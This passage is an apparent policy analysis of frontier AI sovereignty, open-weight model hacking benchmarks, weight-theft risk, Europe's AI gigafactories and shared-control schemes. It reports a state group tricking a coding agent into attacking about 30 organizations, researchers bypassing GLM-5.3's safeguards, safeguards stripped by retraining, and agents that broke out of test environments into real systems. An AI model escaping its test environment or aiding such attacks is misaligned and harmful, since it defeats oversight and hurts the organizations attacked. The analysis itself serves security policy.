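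A few states qualify on money alone. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion, and South Korea has announced $75 billion. Japan could pay too, as could the larger European economies if they gave it the priority of a major weapons program. Britain's current plans are much smaller. Its £2 billion program to expand public computing by 2030 would not quite buy one 100,000-chip cluster, and its best AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

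Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on the way to building frontier AI independently. Countries can't quickly buy the experience of the leading laboratories, and the Emirati and Saudi programs depend on American chips and export terms. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

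Grogan thinks this spending is largely unnecessary. He points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to train and matched a leading OpenAI model, and to GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less initial computation than GPT-4.5. These examples are good evidence that catching up is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that a model costing tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. But the order took away models that were only days old, and DeepSeek's costs are weak evidence of what it costs to be first. A middle-sized country can afford to build models a year or two behind the newest ones, but whether those are enough depends on how much damage an attacker with the newest model could do in the meantime.

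### A layered strategy

Since most states can't buy independence, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial protections at once.

They would start with diplomacy, having governments negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy and defense supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. This approach adds no new sites or copies of model weights. Its value in a crisis is doubtful, though, because Washington turned down one of its closest allies within days. A written agreement might have given Britain a stronger claim, but no court could have enforced it over a weekend in June.

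The next option is domestic inference. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could build a site to run licensed or open-weight models for its own sensitive work and for essential services such as power and hospitals. Only the open-weight models would have remained usable under the June order. A licensed model would perform better while access lasted, but hosting it would put another copy of a closed model at risk of theft.

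Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights of the open-weight fallback on domestic disks, because a government can block a download site as easily as an online service. They also want operators of essential services to use two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to practice switching to the fallback. Regular practice is the least expensive of these measures and perhaps the easiest to neglect. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president took similar precautions against American companies by telling national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Grogan had argued in March that a government holding the weights can't lose them to a vendor's change of policy. He was writing about Washington's dispute with Anthropic, but the argument applies equally to governments that distrust Washington.

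Small countries can also pool their money in regional clusters. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed that Canada share computing power with Britain, other European countries, South Korea and Japan, and that they all use their companies' positions in the supply chain as leverage. Sharing would leave fewer sites to protect, but each member would also depend on the others' permission.

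Finally, Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting ordinary security. Most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, so they think a country with little money gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

Woodward and Rogoyski also answer three objections, one of which is that controls on models are futile because open-weight models spread anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. There is a precedent in strong encryption, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s before largely giving up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this but reply that controls take time to fail, and a country can be harmed in the meantime. The June order fits their reply, since the models were unavailable for 19 days regardless of what happened to open-weight models later.

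Another objection is that AI's hacking ability may level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski think it would be unwise to plan on that. They cite British tests in which the best public models of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best public models from 18 months earlier.

The last objection is that June was an aberration, which the government corrected within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked once. OpenAI's limited release on June 26 offers some support for this, because OpenAI agreed to it at the government's request, without an order. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks it is now settled that the government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. The quick reversal also shows how much harm using this power can do.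 Anthropic had to deny its product to Americans, including the cyber defenders Washington wanted to help.

### Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States built GPS and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other powers spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS. European governments did this despite having been American allies for decades, because no promise about a future crisis could fully reassure them.

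The comparison weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's case for access guarantees. If assurances were not enough for GPS, they are unlikely to be enough for AI, where the supplier is a private company and Washington has already cut off service. Countries are therefore likely to build more national clusters even if the United States does not cut off access again.

But Galileo is a better backup than a national AI model is likely to be. A navigation satellite does the same job for years, and a phone can use signals from several systems at once, while a national model starts to fall behind as soon as its developer finishes it. Galileo also carries little risk of theft, since anyone can receive its open signal and a receiver can't be turned into a satellite. Duplicating AI capability creates new weights to guard or new chips that could run dangerous models. The comparison with Galileo explains why governments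 will want their own AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence that those systems will be worth having.

### The case for keeping the switch

The United States has a serious reason to want this power. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The group did this without stealing any weights. Tech Policy Press reports that American officials acted partly because they suspected Chinese entities could use advanced American models against critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, though it calls a license requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

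If a dangerous weakness appears after a model's release, someone has to be able to withdraw the model. Anthropic, which was subject to the order, supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to how the government had used its authority.

The order was badly targeted. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, yet the order would have let an American criminal use Fable while barring Canadian and British researchers at Anthropic from working on their own company's models. That puzzled even supporters of export controls, such as Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected that the order kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defense. A group of security executives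 told the administration that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hindered them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

Using this power also weakens it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban pushed European and Asian customers toward Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It gives no sales figures, but Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a surge of inquiries in the days after the order. Customers that move to models outside American control are unaffected by later orders, even justified ones. If a future Anthropic model helped attackers far more than Fable did, Washington could make the company stop serving it within hours. It would have no such authority over an equally capable model that a French or Emirati developer ran on its own cluster, so it would have to persuade that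 developer's government to act.

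## Kimi K3 and the spread of capability through published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody, including the developer's own government, can withdraw the model. On July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Claude Fable became available abroad again, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. It did so, but under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If anyone can download a strong model, one more national cluster may add little to proliferation, because the capability has already spread. The size of the added risk depends on how good the published models are and who has the chips to run them.

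K3 is far too large for a personal computer, but many companies could rent enough chips to run it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion used at a time. Forkast (2026) puts the file at about 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per weight. Holding the file in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends using 64 or more chips, which is still a tiny part of a frontier cluster.

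### The British and American tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and asks it to write an attack on each. The model earns credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't reach. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run anything on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American closed models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US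 models by a wide margin*. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did on about 20.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

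Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 30% of the time would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so K3 may be better than it looked. The agencies also ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path through it that was built in deliberately. The result suggests that K3 could take over a small, badly defended network once someone had got it inside, but it is little evidence of whether K3 could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

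The agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. With safeguards on, those models would give an ordinary customer much less help with an attack, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore understates how useful K3 is to someone with no access to stolen weights. It is still the right comparison for judging theft, because a thief could also remove the safeguards.

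### K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and the developer reinforces what works. This time Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above K3's 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

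So removing the attack material reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by less than a fifth. Most of the gain probably came from better general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. The figures also show how much hacking ability post-training can add to weights that were already public. The owner of a national cluster could attempt the same with K3, or train K3.1 Pro on the missing attack material. Either would take far less computing power than training a new model, though the owner would still need people who know how to do it.

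GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came out between the two Kimi models and had weaker protections. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and promotes restricted access as the safer choice. But CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model best at hacking.

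Epoch AI then tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn software patches into attacks. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker who studies it quickly can target users who haven't updated. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Firefox and V8 are different targets, so this result isn't directly comparable with K3's on ExploitBench. But it does mean that K3's failure to achieve full code execution in July no longer indicates what published models can do.

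### The gap between open and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured by counting the days since a closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64. By December 3, K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

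Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The estimated gap is longer for hacking. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure came from simulated networks, where attacks take many steps. UK AISI trusts the network result less because there were fewer networks than tasks. In October, Epoch AI announced a result from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a different index and found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

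| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. The figures in the table may therefore slightly understate the gap. They also count from the date a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have had it for months. A thief inside a training cluster could therefore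 take a model with a larger lead over open models than any of these figures suggest.

### Four routes to a new actor

Someone new can gain a dangerous capability by stealing a model's weights, downloading published weights, training a model on another model's answers, or training one independently. A national cluster has a different role in each case.

| Route | What a national cluster adds | What it doesn't add |
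|---|---|---|
| Theft | Another copy to steal, if it hosts a closed model; chips to run stolen weights | Anything to steal, if it runs only open models |
| Published weights | Chips to run or retrain large models at scale | The weights, which anyone can download |
| Training on a model's answers | Chips for the training | Access to the answers |
| Independent training | Chips for experiments and the final run | Experienced researchers |

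Theft is the only way a cluster can make things worse even if its owner doesn't want the capability. The thief probably won't need that cluster afterwards, because a gang with stolen model weights can try to rent a few dozen chips from a careless company.

When a model's weights are published, a national cluster mostly lets its owner run the model at a larger scale. UK AISI estimated that one long attack run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched or trailed. At those prices, a small attacker does not need a national cluster. The cluster's owner, however, gets a large service that no foreign supplier can monitor or limit, and becomes responsible for setting limits. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users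 to give it explicit boundaries.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many requests and trains its own model to imitate the replies. The Decoder covers an American accusation that Moonshot did this with Claude Fable and also used restricted chips. Distillation could explain why K3 was close to the frontier in general but poor at writing attacks. Fable's safeguards block most hacking requests, so its answers would contain few attacks to imitate. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 launched, and Moonshot made up most of K3's shortfall within about three months. A national cluster can provide the computing power for distillation but not the stronger model's answers, and the developer of a closed model can still watch for suspicious accounts and ban them.

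A national cluster contributes most to independent training. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argues that few secrets remain in AI development and that several developers can usually match a new model within months. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Giving more governments chips removes a main barrier if the main barriers are data and chips, but it helps less if know-how matters more, as Woodward and Rogoyski think. DeepSeek's success fits both views because the company already had a strong research team.

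Most states could at best train a model 12 months behind the frontier, while models with published weights, which anyone can download, are three to seven months behind. A state that trains its own model gets control over how it is trained and which languages it works best in, but doesn't gain a dangerous capability that others lack.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a theft, a release or a new cluster makes possible beyond what attackers could do without it. For a stolen model, this risk depends on how far the model is ahead of the best open one. Suppose open models catch up six months after a closed model's release. A thief who copies the weights two months after release gains a four-month lead, while one who copies them from a training site four months before release gains ten months. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of hosting abroad by waiting to send its newest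 model there, although the host may then doubt that the arrangement is worth what it pays.

A lead of a few months can help defenders a lot. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable model was public. UK AISI also describes this lead as time to prepare. A secret theft takes away that time without warning anyone. Publication gives far more people the capability, but defenders know they have to hurry and can use the same model.

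The average gap can also understate a stolen model's value for a specific purpose. In July K3 was 95 days behind in general ability, but it could not achieve full code execution on any ExploitBench flaw. Someone who stole one of the best closed models that month would have gained much more than a 95-day head start in writing such attacks. The gap in hacking also doesn't indicate the gap in biology, where Adler fears a freely downloadable model that helps amateurs make weapons. Defenders can't send out a patch against a biological weapon, though Adler accepts that the difficulty of getting laboratory materials may stop amateurs anyway.

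All this holds only if somebody keeps publishing strong models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' releases, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A stolen model would then stay ahead of published models for longer, and a cluster holding a closed model would become a more valuable target.

Chips limit how much anyone with the weights, including a thief, can do at once. The 35,000 chips that the United States approved for each of the two Gulf companies in November 2025 would make about 550 groups of 64, each able to run K3 for many users at a time. Attacking a single target takes far less computing power. If each attempt on a network had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success and would cost about $920 at GLM-5.2's estimated price. The true odds are lower because real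 defenders might notice the failures and shut the attacker out.

More attempts help only with attacks that the model can sometimes complete. An attacker with K3 and 35,000 chips could try thousands of weakly defended networks at once, but might still fail to exploit a browser flaw that a better model could exploit with 64 chips. Large clusters therefore increase the danger of wide campaigns much more than that of a single attack by a small group. Governments own the national clusters, so the risk depends on whether a government would run such a campaign itself, or would notice a customer doing so.

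### The unilateralist's curse

More independent developers also mean more people who can decide to publish. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". When several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgment, the step happens too often, even if all of them want only the common good. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV, and the finding will be published if even one of them thinks it should be.

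Suppose publishing a certain model would do net harm, scored as −1. Developers' estimates of this score vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would make that mistake about 16% of the time. With five developers, the model is published if even the most optimistic one estimates a score above zero. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

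In April 2026, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public because of its hacking ability. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that Anthropic's testers easily got around, and in October Moonshot trimmed K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders about five months but did not keep the capability from spreading.

The example with five developers overstates the risk in one way and understates it in another. Developers read many of the same test results, so their errors are partly shared, and five of them may behave more like two or three independent ones. But real developers don't want only the common good. One that is behind can win users by giving its model away, so it may publish even when it has judged the danger correctly.

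A release also has to beat what is already public to add any capability. On December 1 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's list. Ergo scored 323 on the index, while K3.1 Pro, which had been available for four weeks, scored 337. Ergo gives users an American alternative, but on this measure it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already download. Most new national developers will probably be as far behind as Amazon or further. The curse becomes serious when a cluster brings in a developer that can overtake the best published model, and few governments can afford that every year.

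Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to the others' judgment instead of acting alone. The parties could pool their evidence, lower their own estimates when they see that others have held back, or leave the decision to a group or an institution. Joint tests like those on K3 could supply the shared evidence. But UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither had the power to stop the release. Giving several governments each a veto would let the most pessimistic one decide, and useful models would stay closed too often.

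### Where restricted users go

The curse seems to be a reason to have fewer developers and fewer published models. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others replied in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to policymakers that week. Both sides had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and the closed developers compete with those models. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban and decided against it.

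The best argument against restriction, made in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), is that people who lose access turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit their use. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. Restricting downloads also would not protect the safeguards of closed models that customers are allowed to retrain. Researchers have removed safeguards from both open and closed models by retraining them on as few as ten examples.

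This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but much of it concerns people who pose little danger. An office worker who ignores a ban on chatbots is unlikely to launch a cyberattack. A hospital that switches from an American model to a Chinese one becomes harder for the US government to supervise, but not more dangerous. The argument is stronger for states, which can smuggle chips in bulk and train their own models, and weakest for small groups that can use only the models others publish. A restriction would protect against these groups if every capable developer followed it, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models came from companies that American rules could not bind.

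Gomes distinguishes restriction alone from restriction combined with a supervised alternative, such as cheap access to a monitored cloud. A national cluster could provide that alternative by running K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 for local hospitals, companies and universities, verifying its customers' identities, and keeping logs that an inspector can read. Without it, those users would rent chips abroad or run the model on their own machines, unmonitored. Anyone planning an attack would avoid such a site, and its existence would not hinder them.

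Gomes would go further and build safeguards into chips so they could prove what they were running and block large jobs from unapproved users. This would cover private machines as well as national clusters, but the chips already in use lack such controls and will keep working for years. Until they wear out, data center operators will have to do most of the checking. A government can require its cluster's operator to identify tenants and record what they run without waiting for new hardware. But it can also exempt its own army or intelligence service, and the logs would then offer no protection against misuse by the cluster's largest customer.

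## Europe's AI gigafactories and proposals to share clusters

The European Union plans to support up to seven large AI data centers, which it calls AI gigafactories. Private consortia would build and run them, while EU bodies and national governments would buy computing time and approve sensitive customers. Because several governments would watch the same site, each should find it harder to exempt its own army or intelligence service from monitoring. They would still need enough qualified monitors.

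### Size, money and bidders

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened bidding for AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and require at least 75,000 for a moderate-size gigafactory and at least 100,000 for a larger one. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that is the EU's most powerful AI site of this kind, has about 24,000. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four moderate sites and three large ones are planned, which together would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought slightly more than 600,000 into China through 2025.

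The sites would start smaller. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary, non-binding slides from June, gives a starting minimum of 25,000 chips for a moderate site and 40,000 for a large one.

These numbers are small by American standards. *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (The Future Society, 2026) projects that the largest foreign data centers will have roughly 50 times the computing power of each gigafactory when the first gigafactories open, and perhaps 200 times by 2030. A gigafactory could still train a strong model. The Biden administration's lapsed control on model weights set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 75,000 of them would reach that threshold in about 39 days, and a site 50 times as powerful would reach it in less than a day.

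*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports an advertised budget of €30 billion, with about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Little of the public money is firmly committed. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and that a further €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the committed public money would cover less than a tenth of the cost of seven. Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the operators have to finance construction themselves and find other customers.

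An informal call had drawn 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states joined the purchasing agreement. In October, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, reportedly because it had received no formal bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders in a complicated tender have little reason to file three weeks early. On November 5, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the moderate sites until February 4, 2027, this time to let member states finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

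The December deadline still applied to the three large sites. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for these (Haeck, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, 2026). Portugal's bid centers on the port of Sines and includes up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC JU would match (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). EuroHPC JU expects to select sites in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the first should open in the second half of 2028 if nothing else slips.

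### Tenants and their models

EuroHPC JU wants the gigafactories to serve researchers, public authorities and companies, especially start-ups and other small firms. A start-up that trains its own model there increases the number of model developers. Bidders earn points for the range of services they offer, and the top tier includes access to advanced models, open or proprietary. If the operator runs a proprietary model on its own chips, the site holds another copy of that model's weights.

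Large foreign cloud companies can also rent capacity. Open Future points out that the tender lets them act as anchor customers, whose long contracts make a site profitable, and keep control of the services they run. Those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". An American company could therefore serve American models from a European gigafactory under American law. An order like the one of June 2026 would stop that service as completely as the June order stopped Fable elsewhere.

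The June slides also require sites to be immune to non-EU laws that reach across borders. This is hard to reconcile with another condition in the slides, that sites buying American chips comply with any American restrictions on their use. Because most of the chips will be American, the plan does more to keep European data from foreign authorities than to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

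The slides set stricter rules for customers. Operators must screen users and admit only those from like-minded countries, and high-risk customers from anywhere else need prior approval. A Public Governance Body, with one representative from the Commission and one from each contributing national authority, would also have to approve major changes in a site's ownership or purpose. Operators may not move chips elsewhere without permission. These conditions are public, but the US Commerce Department has not published the security terms for the chips it approved for the Gulf.

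### Security for the weights

The tender promises users exclusive control of their own AI models. Operators must take "all necessary physical, technical, and organisational measures" to protect the sites and data. Unlike RAND's security levels, this requirement doesn't specify which attackers a site has to withstand. The slides add that critical applications require enhanced security.

The Future Society had made a more specific proposal in May: SL2 to SL3 security for most commercial and research work, and at least one gigafactory used only for sensitive work at SL4 to SL5, with hardware that can prove what software is running. It argued that developers and governments increasingly make access to advanced models conditional on security, so Europe might not get the best models without such a site.

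One well-protected site for all of Europe would be better than seven with average security, because a developer would have to place its weights in only one building. Securing that site would be demanding, especially at SL5, which is hard to combine with serving customers. SL4 is a more realistic target, and the security level has to be chosen before construction.

A gigafactory can be spread across several sites. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium of Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda that plans to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden still to be chosen, and run them as one gigafactory. In its slides, EuroHPC JU expects smaller linked sites to provide backup and take on extra work. Spreading sites across four countries also protects better against a local disaster than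 keeping them in one.

The links could also let an intruder move from one site to the next, as in the 2020 supercomputer break-ins. Using the invented odds from earlier, four sites holding the same weights would have about a 33% chance of at least one theft in five years, compared with 10% for one site. The consortium could avoid most of that increase by keeping closed models at its best-protected site and running open-weight models at the other three.

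### The AI Office's powers and staff

Several authorities would supervise a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU enforces the contract, national authorities supervise data center cybersecurity under the EU's NIS2 directive, and the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A theft of model weights could involve failures in all of these areas. Europe could end up like the United States after 2001, where GAO found many agencies involved with high-containment laboratories but none responsible for them as a whole.

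The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. For these tests, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

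The AI Act also contains a security duty that applies directly to weights. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which 75,000 H100 equivalents could perform in about four days. Most developers that train large models at a gigafactory would therefore be covered. But the duty falls on the developer, who may be a tenant with little control over the site's guards, wiring or other tenants.

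The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125 employees in 2025, by the Commission's count. Only one of its units worked mainly on model safety. Others dealt with research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. That year the office also sought about €9 million of outside technical help in assessing dangerous capabilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory duties, reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year at about the same time. A headcount for the American testing center, CAISI, is harder to find than funding figures, but Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to set up its predecessor. These figures are old and measure different things, so they support only a rough comparison. Britain had the largest group of specialist testers but depended on developers' cooperation, whereas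 the Commission could legally require access.

Even a large team of model testers would not be enough to check security at the gigafactories. Testers who query a model through an interface can learn whether it helps with hacking, but not whether a contractor can leave with a copy of its weights. Checking that requires site visits by people who understand networks, hardware and building security.

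### Whether the law covers tests

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly to open that month, over the agents that had broken out of test environments. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing, so the Commission may soon have to show how far its powers extend.

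The companies' argument relies on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. They can say that they meant to test in a simulation and reached real systems by accident. The Commission can answer that real organizations were attacked, regardless of intent. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale during the test. And the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that come from development, which would make little sense if it covered nothing before release.

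The outcome matters for weight theft as well as for accidents. A model's lead over published ones is longest before its release, so its weights are most valuable to a thief then. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would begin only after that period. EuroHPC JU could partly cover the period by contract, for instance by requiring every gigafactory to report security incidents from its first day, whether or not the affected model is on the market.

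### Proposals for shared control

Countries that can't afford or protect a frontier cluster of their own could share one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has proposed a compute coalition whose members would pool computing power. An Oxford blueprint for multinational development goes further and would have countries build advanced AI together.

Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher, proposed in 2025 that each country regulate its own frontier AI developers and that an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, monitor and certify the national rules. Under a companion treaty, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield also suggested that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies.

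These arrangements distribute control differently. The rows on the coalition and joint development are inferences about how such arrangements would most naturally work.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who inspects | What a member gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactory in several countries | Each tenant | The operator, EuroHPC JU and the funding governments | The sole say over sensitive customers |
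| Compute coalition | Each developer, on shared chips | The host country, or members jointly | Certain access, if the chips are abroad |
| Joint development | The joint project | Members jointly | The freedom to release or withhold a model alone |
| International agency | Each country's developers | The agency, through national regulators | The freedom to run advanced chips without inspection |

Only joint development clearly reduces the number of models worth stealing. A coalition reduces the number of sites, but a shared site could hold several developers' weights, so one intruder might reach them all. Belfield's agency might leave the number of sites unchanged but make each one safer.

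The main worry for a member of a joint project is that its partners might cut it off, as Washington cut off Britain in June 2026. Every member could guard against this by keeping its own copy of the weights, but the project would then have as many copies to protect as the national clusters it replaced.

Cryptography offers a compromise. Each member stores an encrypted copy of the model's weights, and the project splits the key into shares so that, for example, any four of seven members can unlock the copy together. If each share had a 10% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, a thief would have about a 0.3% chance of getting four. If each member had a 10% chance of being unreachable in a crisis, the chance that too few remained to unlock the copy would also be about 0.3%. The 10% figures are invented for illustration. The protection ends when the members unlock the weights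 and start running the model. The scheme also protects a country only from a single powerful partner, since a member that the others outvote still loses access.

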